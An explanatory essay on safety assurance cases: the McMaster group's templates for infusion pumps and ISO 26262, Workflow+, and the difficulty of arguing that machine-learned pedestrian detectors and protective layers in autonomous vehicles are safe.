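The 2015 paper follows one hazard of infusion pumps, buffer overflow, through to its evidence. A buffer overflow occurs when a program writes more data into an area of memory than it can hold. If a pump has space to record 100 doses and the program writes a 101st without checking, it may overwrite whatever is stored next, which could be the delivery rate. Wassyng and colleagues report that buffer overflows in approved pumps had led to patients' deaths, and cite a 2007 incident report about a Baxter pump.

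Static analysis tools, which examine a program's code without running it, can easily find such errors. In the group's structure, the branch would look roughly like this:

- **Top claim:** the pump does what its designers intended, with tolerable risk, in the setting where people will use it.
  - **Sub-claim:** the finished pump adequately meets its requirements and adds no unmitigated hazards.
    - **Sub-claim:** the software is free from common runtime errors, including buffer overflows.
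      - **Evidence required:** the results of a static analysis of all the pump's software.
      - **Acceptance criterion:** the analysis leaves no unresolved anomalies.

The FDA had recommended this analysis in its December 2014 guidance. A manufacturer could still use another method, such as a programming language that prevents many of these errors, together with a certified compiler (the program that translates the code for the machine). It could also use both, so that the claim did not depend on a single tool. The reasoning from the evidence to the claim needs care, because an analysis that produces no warnings is convincing only if the tool would have found the errors.

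This branch does not cover whether the pump calculates the right dose. That depends on the requirements, which have their own branch under the top claim. Most of the hazard analysis belongs in that requirements branch. The FDA gives hazards a much more central role. In *The Role of Evidence in the Review of Infusion Pumps*, slides for a Software Certification Consortium meeting, Chapman (2015) quotes the agency's definition of a safety case as an argument that the pump "adequately addresses hazards associated with its intended use".

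Wassyng and his co-authors support their different structure with an example of the workarounds he worries about. They had heard that operators of radiation machines sometimes removed a protective cone because they could not otherwise treat obese patients. An analyst might dismiss this as unlikely, but would be more likely to notice the problem if the argument had to show that the machine could treat all its intended patients. The story is hearsay, though it is more concrete than anything in his 2019 slides.

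The paper offers the buffer overflow example as evidence that templates have benefits. The example does show that naming a claim and its evidence gives manufacturers clearer instructions, but the paper gives no figures on whether pumps failed less often after the FDA issued its guidance.

### Deriving a template from ISO 26262

Writing a template from scratch is a large job, but carmakers already have a detailed standard to start from, ISO 26262. It covers the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, including their software. Chowdhury, Lin and colleagues (2017), from the McMaster group and Toyota InfoTechnology Center in California, developed ten rules for turning the standard into a template and described eight of them in *Principles for Systematic Development of an Assurance Case Template from ISO 26262*. Their main example is adaptive cruise control, which adjusts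 a car's speed to the traffic ahead.

The rule they call "Flip-It" deals with the fact that the standard mostly prescribes steps in a process. Each step becomes a claim:

| Step in ISO 26262 | Claim in the template |
|---|---|
| 1. Define the system | The system has a definition |
| 2. Start the safety life cycle | A safety plan exists |
| 3. Analyse hazards and assess risks | Engineers have verified the safety goals |
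| 4. Write the functional safety concept | Engineers have verified the functional safety concept |

The functional safety concept describes how the system will achieve its safety goals. Engineers work down the table, but the argument reverses this order, with the table's last claim at the top and each claim depending on the one before it in the table.

Another rule is that a claim that depends on several others needs a sub-claim for each. ISO 26262 gives each hazardous event an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, which determines how strict the safety measures must be. Engineers derive the level from how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where that harm could happen, and how well the driver could control the event. The claim that the level is correct therefore needs a sub-claim for each of these three estimates.

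The acceptance criteria also come from the standard. For example, to support a claim that the software safety requirements pass a quality review, a developer must supply the requirements and a report of the review. Another part of the standard lists five characteristics and three attributes that safety requirements should have, and these become the criteria for the report.

They add a safeguard for claims that depend on completeness. A claim that the developers have dealt with all the hazards means little if some were overlooked. The template therefore also requires a claim that a serious search found no others, supported by evidence of the search's thoroughness, its results and the expertise of the people who did it. This cannot prove that the list is complete, but it at least lets an assessor judge how thoroughly the team searched.

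Chowdhury and colleagues calculated that Flip-It applies to 218 of ISO 26262's 349 core requirements, or about 63%. The rule for extracting acceptance criteria applies to only about 5% of all 519 requirements they counted. This suggests that a template made from the standard will inherit much of the process focus that Wassyng has criticised, since a claim that a safety plan exists is still a claim about process.

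The flipped chain also seems to fail Wassyng's own test for an argument. A good safety concept needs correct safety goals, but correct goals don't show that the concept will achieve them. Showing that requires another claim, which the simplified example leaves out. The paper shows that engineers can convert the standard's clauses into claims systematically, and the authors had found no clause they could not include. They do not report using the template to develop a car. Wassyng moved on from templates to Workflow+, a more formal framework that Diskin, Annable and colleagues set out in *Assurance via Workflow+ Modelling and Conformance* (2019).

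### The defence of safety cases, and the evidence

In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021) answer some of these criticisms. They work at the University of York, where Tim Kelly developed GSN. They reject the complaint that developers write safety cases only at the end of a project. The method's founders said from the beginning that the case should develop along with the system. Wassyng's group knows this, but says that companies often ignore the advice. The York researchers take the risk of confirmation bias seriously, and they call the prescriptive standards proposed by Wassyng and his colleagues a credible rival to safety cases.

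One of their examples is a diagram from a British defence standard, which indicates that a safety case needs more argument and evidence when the problem or its solution is less familiar. This resembles Vincenti's distinction between normal design and radical design, where engineers lack some of the established methods. A template makes most sense for a product such as an insulin pump, because people have built many similar ones and know roughly what evidence to ask for. For a new kind of system, nobody may know enough to write the template. Wassyng and his co-authors concede part of this in their 2016 chapter, where they say that templates cannot yet handle systems assembled from existing systems.

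Neither side has good evidence that its approach makes systems safer. Habli and colleagues call the evidence for safety cases weak. They consider reports on large projects that used safety cases little more than detailed anecdotes, and the main review of whether assurance cases work relied on published literature and interviews. Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues interviewed nine practitioners and safety experts for *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018), but such interviews can only show what people think of the method. Habli and colleagues add that the evidence for most other safety activities is also weak, because serious accidents are rare and companies seldom share their data.

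There is even less evidence for templates. The 2016 chapter reports preliminary results for infusion pumps and early ideas for cars, and states that there is no proof yet that one structure can serve a whole class of products. Infusion pump failures show that following process standards was not enough to make the pumps safe, but they do not show that a template would have prevented the failures.

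Habli and colleagues outlined a study that could produce better evidence. It would track aircraft software for five years and compare the number of safety events involving software with a full safety case, software with only a detailed hazard log, and software with the documents that the aviation standard DO-178C requires. They suggested that a more rigorous argument might make little difference for a conventional braking system but might reduce safety events for an aircraft that taxis itself. Their design does not include a template, and they were unsure whether industry would pay for the study.

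## Autonomous vehicles and machine learning

Templates are least suited to unfamiliar systems, and a self-driving car is one of these, in large part because it uses machine learning. Since 2019, Wassyng's work on machine learning appears to consist of only one joint paper, two master's theses he supervised with Lawford, and a few questions in a talk.

In *Sentinel* (2022), Deevy, Wassyng and colleagues observe that work on AI in vehicles has concentrated on performance and accuracy, while work on safety has lagged. They focus on Level 5 vehicles, which drive themselves everywhere and have no human driver to take over. They propose Sentinel, a fault-tolerant architecture that organises a car's software so that the car stays safe when part of it fails.

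The design comes from a thesis of the same name by Deevy (2019), who lists high complexity, high variability and low diagnosability as troublesome properties of AI techniques. Low diagnosability is especially awkward for certification. When a conventional program fails, an analyst can look for the faulty line, but a neural network has no line that states the rule it should have followed. Guided by a hazard analysis, Deevy combined features of existing architectures, then wrote an assurance case listing the assumptions and evidence that a safe vehicle would need.

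The other thesis, Shah's *Safe-AV* (2019), mentions machine learning only briefly. Shah reviewed accidents involving partly automated cars, applied System-Theoretic Process Analysis to a basic vehicle design, and added safety mechanisms based on the results. The design draws on the Simplex architecture, in which a complex controller normally runs the system and a simpler, more trusted one takes over when a monitor detects a problem.

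Like Darlington's, both designs put safeguards around something too complex to check fully. The assurance case in the 2022 paper is an argument that Sentinel is at least as safe as other architectures for autonomous vehicles, but even the safest of these could be too dangerous for a car with no driver.

### The laundry robot

In his 2019 talk at York, Wassyng asked whether a machine needs to learn at all. He imagined a robot that fetches clothes, washes and dries them, and puts them away. It might have to climb stairs with a load, sort the clothes, choose a washing programme and decide what can go in the dryer. He wrote "Do we really need to?" beside the stairs and the sorting, and then "We have choices!" People could put sorted laundry into bins next to the machines and leave the rest to the robot. He asked whether that would be "complete enough".

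Sorting is the part of the job that most needs machine learning, because rules for telling wool from cotton in a heap of clothes are hard to write. With the bins, a person does the sorting, and a robot that empties the wool bin only has to select the wool programme.

For vehicles, Wassyng thought the obvious lesson was to build infrastructure that makes driving easier and safer. To give an example that is not his, a traffic light could transmit its colour by radio so that a car would not have to recognise it in a camera image. He warned that infrastructure would add cybersecurity problems (an attacker might fake the traffic light's signal), and he asked what happens when a car has to go where there is no infrastructure.

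Wassyng left the question about machine learning open and did not return to it in the rest of his slides. Pedestrians are another difficulty for his suggestion. Some driverless metros keep people off the track with walls and platform doors, but cities can't do that on most streets.

### How Workflow+ works

Much of the McMaster group's work on vehicles concerns Workflow+, which it has developed with General Motors. Workflow+ grew out of dissatisfaction with Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), whose diagrams mostly leave out the data behind an argument. Diskin and colleagues found a mistake in an example from the GSN community standard. The example is an argument that a control system is safe because its developers have dealt with every identified hazard. This follows only if they have identified all the hazards. The diagram includes that assumption but attaches it to a lower step, which doesn't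 need it because it only goes through the identified hazards one by one.

Annable, Bayzat and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Driven Safety of Autonomous Vehicles*, explain Workflow+ with the risk ratings that ISO 26262 requires. The method works roughly as follows:

1. Before development, experts model the process and its data. In this example, engineers take a hazardous event, such as a car braking for no reason on a motorway. They rate its severity, controllability and frequency, and software then looks up the integrity level. The model links each result to the data it came from, and these links are the "plus" in the name.
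2. The experts add checks. Some concern structure, such as a rule that every hazardous event has exactly one severity rating, and a program can check these. Others concern content, such as a rule that a reviewer has judged the rating valid.
3. They build the argument from the checks. If a severity rating exists and a reviewer has approved it, the argument treats it as correct. If all three ratings are correct and the lookup software is trustworthy, the integrity level is correct too.
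4. Engineers carry out the process for a real car and record the results. If the records pass every check, the argument written in advance applies to that car.
5. When something changes, a tool follows the links to find what the change affects. If an update lets the car brake harder, for example, the severity rating may be out of date, and so may the integrity level and every claim that depends on it.

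The tracing is meant to solve the problem of the light on the insulin pump's screen, which affected claims on distant branches of a GSN diagram. Tracing matters more now that carmakers update cars' software remotely. Each update creates a new variant of the car, and no mechanic is there if the update fails. In *Using Workflow+ to Assure Safety of Automotive Over-the-Air Software Updates*, Annable, Lawford and colleagues (2024) say that the tracing must find every affected claim but should avoid flagging unaffected ones, which would waste engineers' time. They were still working on support for families of similar cars and on generating arguments semi-automatically.

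They had also found that technical details cluttered the argument and made it harder to reuse. They now keep each test's plan and results in the evidence, and in the argument they claim only that every test passed and that the engineers planned each one adequately. *Principled Safety Assurance Arguments* (2026), by Annable, Lawford and colleagues, sets out principles for organising information in this way.

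*Model-Driven Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* anticipates driverless cars but does not discuss learned components. Its worked example is a set of ratings that people assign and other people review. The abstract of *Principled Safety Assurance Arguments* does not mention learned components either. Workflow+ could record which images a team used to train a network and who reviewed them, but neither paper tests whether such records would be enough.

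One reason to doubt it is that, in the ratings example, the step from "a reviewer approved it" to "it is correct" depends entirely on the reviewer, and a reviewer can check a severity rating far more easily than a million labelled images. Annable, Bayzat and colleagues also concede that Workflow+ does not itself ensure that a process takes safety into account; experts have to judge whether it does.

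Diskin and colleagues define a system as acceptably safe if its manufacturer has a good enough process for that class of systems and has followed it well enough, so the definition relies heavily on expert judgement. Experts can draw on long experience to judge a process for making brakes, but they have much less experience with machine-learned driving systems. Diskin and colleagues acknowledge that a new system lacks the long and varied use that would justify confidence in it.

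Retraining would also make the tracing less useful. When a programmer edits one module of a well-divided program, most of the others stay the same. But retraining a neural network can change its response to any image, so engineers would have to reconsider every earlier test.

### The two claims applied to a pedestrian detector

Wassyng's two central claims are about complete requirements and a compliant implementation. He has not published work applying them to a learned component, so the following example is not his. Suppose a car brakes automatically for pedestrians, using a neural network to find them in camera images and conventional software to decide when to brake.

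Ordinary engineering methods can handle some of the requirements. At 50 km/h a car travels about 14 metres a second. If it takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, it stops in about 21 metres. The network therefore has to detect a pedestrian from at least that far away. Engineers could write the braking rule as a tabular expression and check it for gaps and overlaps.

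The term "pedestrian" is hard to specify. It should presumably cover a person in a wheelchair, a child on a scooter and someone bending down to pick up a bag, but not a life-size photograph on the side of a bus. Even if everyone agreed on a full list, nobody would know how to turn it into conditions on the pixels of an image. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes the same problem with specifying that an image contains a car.

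Developers use labelled images in place of a specification, but these are always incomplete because nobody can collect every possible image. The labels can also be wrong, for instance if the person labelling an image overlooks somebody in the background. Diskin and colleagues note that a modern car can interact with other cars, pedestrians, weather and roads in endless ways, so any hazard analysis based on a finite number of simulations may miss hazards.

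Without a complete requirement, developers can't show full compliance. They can measure how often the network makes mistakes on images not used in its training, but that rate depends on the mix of images. Suppose the network misses 0.1% of pedestrians in clear weather and 10% in snow. If 1% of the pedestrians in the test images are in snow, the network misses about 0.2% overall. In a city where half the pedestrians are in snow, the same network misses about 5%.

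Engineers call this distribution shift, meaning that the conditions in use differ from those in the data. The developers in this example could have found the problem by reporting the results for snow separately. They can't do that for a condition nobody thought of, and the overall score doesn't show how high the error rate could be there. A network can also get the right answers for the wrong reasons. The National Academies describe a system for telling bears from dogs that turned out to rely on snow in the background.

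Wassyng recommends backing up tests with mathematical verification. For neural networks, researchers can prove some narrow properties, such as that a sufficiently small change to an image's pixels will not alter the network's answer. According to the National Academies, these methods do not scale to large networks, so developers have to rely on testing. Such a proof also would not show that the answer is correct. A network could give the same wrong answer for two nearly identical images of a child.

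### Certifying the network or relying on it less

Researchers at the University of York developed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method for building a safety case for the learned component itself. Developers start with the safety requirements of the whole system and turn them into requirements for the component. They then justify the data, the training, the testing and the component's installation in the system, filling in a standard pattern of argument at each stage.

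For the pedestrian detector, the developers might set a maximum miss rate for people within a certain distance and list the light and weather conditions in which it applies. They would have to argue that the images include enough snow and that the tests measure performance in snow separately. After installation, they would test the detector as part of the car, where a dirty camera or a slow processor could cause failures that never appeared in the laboratory.

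AMLAS resembles the McMaster group's templates in that developers know from the start what they will have to argue. But it is designed for many kinds of learned component, so developers still have to decide the acceptable miss rate for their own product, whereas a template could set one for a whole class of products.

AMLAS requires developers to state what they are using in place of the missing definition of a pedestrian and to defend that choice. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) cites a published safety case in which Borg and colleagues followed AMLAS for SMIRK, an emergency braking system that uses machine learning to detect pedestrians, much like the detector above. Their work is good evidence that engineers can write the whole argument, but weak evidence about safety on city streets, because SMIRK runs in a simulator and under a deliberately narrow set of conditions.

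This scheme would be harder to apply to some newer driving systems. A vision-language-action (VLA) model can turn camera images into driving decisions within a single learned system, which leaves no separate pedestrian detector to make a safety case for.

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby prefer to rely on machine learning as little as possible. They believe engineers need a nearly complete understanding of how a critical component works, and do not expect engineers to gain that understanding of learned components. They would surround these components with layers of simpler systems, some of them conventional software that engineers can check thoroughly. Wassyng similarly argues for separating safety from control.

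The approach differs from York's partly in emphasis. Bloomfield also worked on *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021), which offers argument templates for systems with machine learning, including one for a safety monitor.

Conventional software can check some parts of driving better than others. In *Model-Centered Assurance*, Jha, Rushby and Shankar divide a self-driving car into perception, which builds a model of the surroundings, and action, which uses the model to decide what to do. Both may use machine learning. Conventional software can check an action against the model using ordinary physics. If the model contains a pedestrian 15 metres ahead, for example, the software can reject a plan to continue at 50 km/h, because the car needs 21 metres to stop. But if the perception network has missed the pedestrian, the model shows an empty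 road and the plan passes the check.

### Can a car have a simple protective system?

Darlington's shutdown systems would be hard to copy in a car that might miss a pedestrian. A reactor's sensors measure pressure directly, but no sensor directly measures whether a person is about to step into the road. A protective system that has to detect this may need its own learned detector, which would mean it was no longer simple. A 2022 article in KANBrief, a German newsletter on occupational safety, describes safety concepts whose protection layers have to use software that the proposed European rules would class as AI.

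Even deciding when to switch the automation off can require perception based on machine learning. The National Academies give the example of a car that should drive itself only on motorways, in daylight and good weather. It can use satellite navigation to check that it is on a motorway, but it may need computer vision to detect fog, and that check will sometimes be wrong too.

Bloomfield and Rushby accept that many protective systems for cars will need some learned perception. They suggest ways to depend on it less, such as using diverse systems and restricting each one to narrow conditions. But John Thomas's objection to diversity in reactors also applies here, since two networks trained on similar images may fail to recognise the same unusual pedestrian.

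A protective system may be able to avoid a collision just by detecting that something solid is in the way, without recognising it as a pedestrian. In a McMaster master's thesis, *Safety Enhancement of AI-Enabled Autonomous Vehicle Architectures via Assurance Case Design Analysis*, Faron (2026) works with a car design from a student competition. The design's AI perception lacked the safeguards that a safety-critical system needs. Faron proposed adding a second perception layer that uses only deterministic algorithms, which always give the same output for the same input. This layer compares its results with the AI's and overrides the driving commands if the two sets of results differ.

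Both layers in Faron's design use the same sensor data, so a blinded sensor could defeat both. False alarms are also more dangerous in a car than in a reactor, because a car that brakes hard for a drifting plastic bag may be hit from behind.

A layer that reacts only to obstacles in the car's path can also respond too late. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 15 metres in front of a car travelling at 50 km/h. The layer begins to respond at that moment, and with the reaction time and braking assumed earlier, the car will still be travelling at about 32 km/h when it hits the pedestrian. To stop in time, the system would have to notice someone on the pavement who is about to cross. It can't slow down for every lamp post, so it still needs recognition to tell people from posts.

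At 20 km/h, the same car stops in about 5 metres. A simple obstacle check could protect people much better around a slow shuttle, especially on a route where fences or wide pavements keep pedestrians at a distance. As with the laundry bins, the task becomes easier because the machine has to do less. Passengers would then have to decide whether a 20 km/h shuttle is complete enough.
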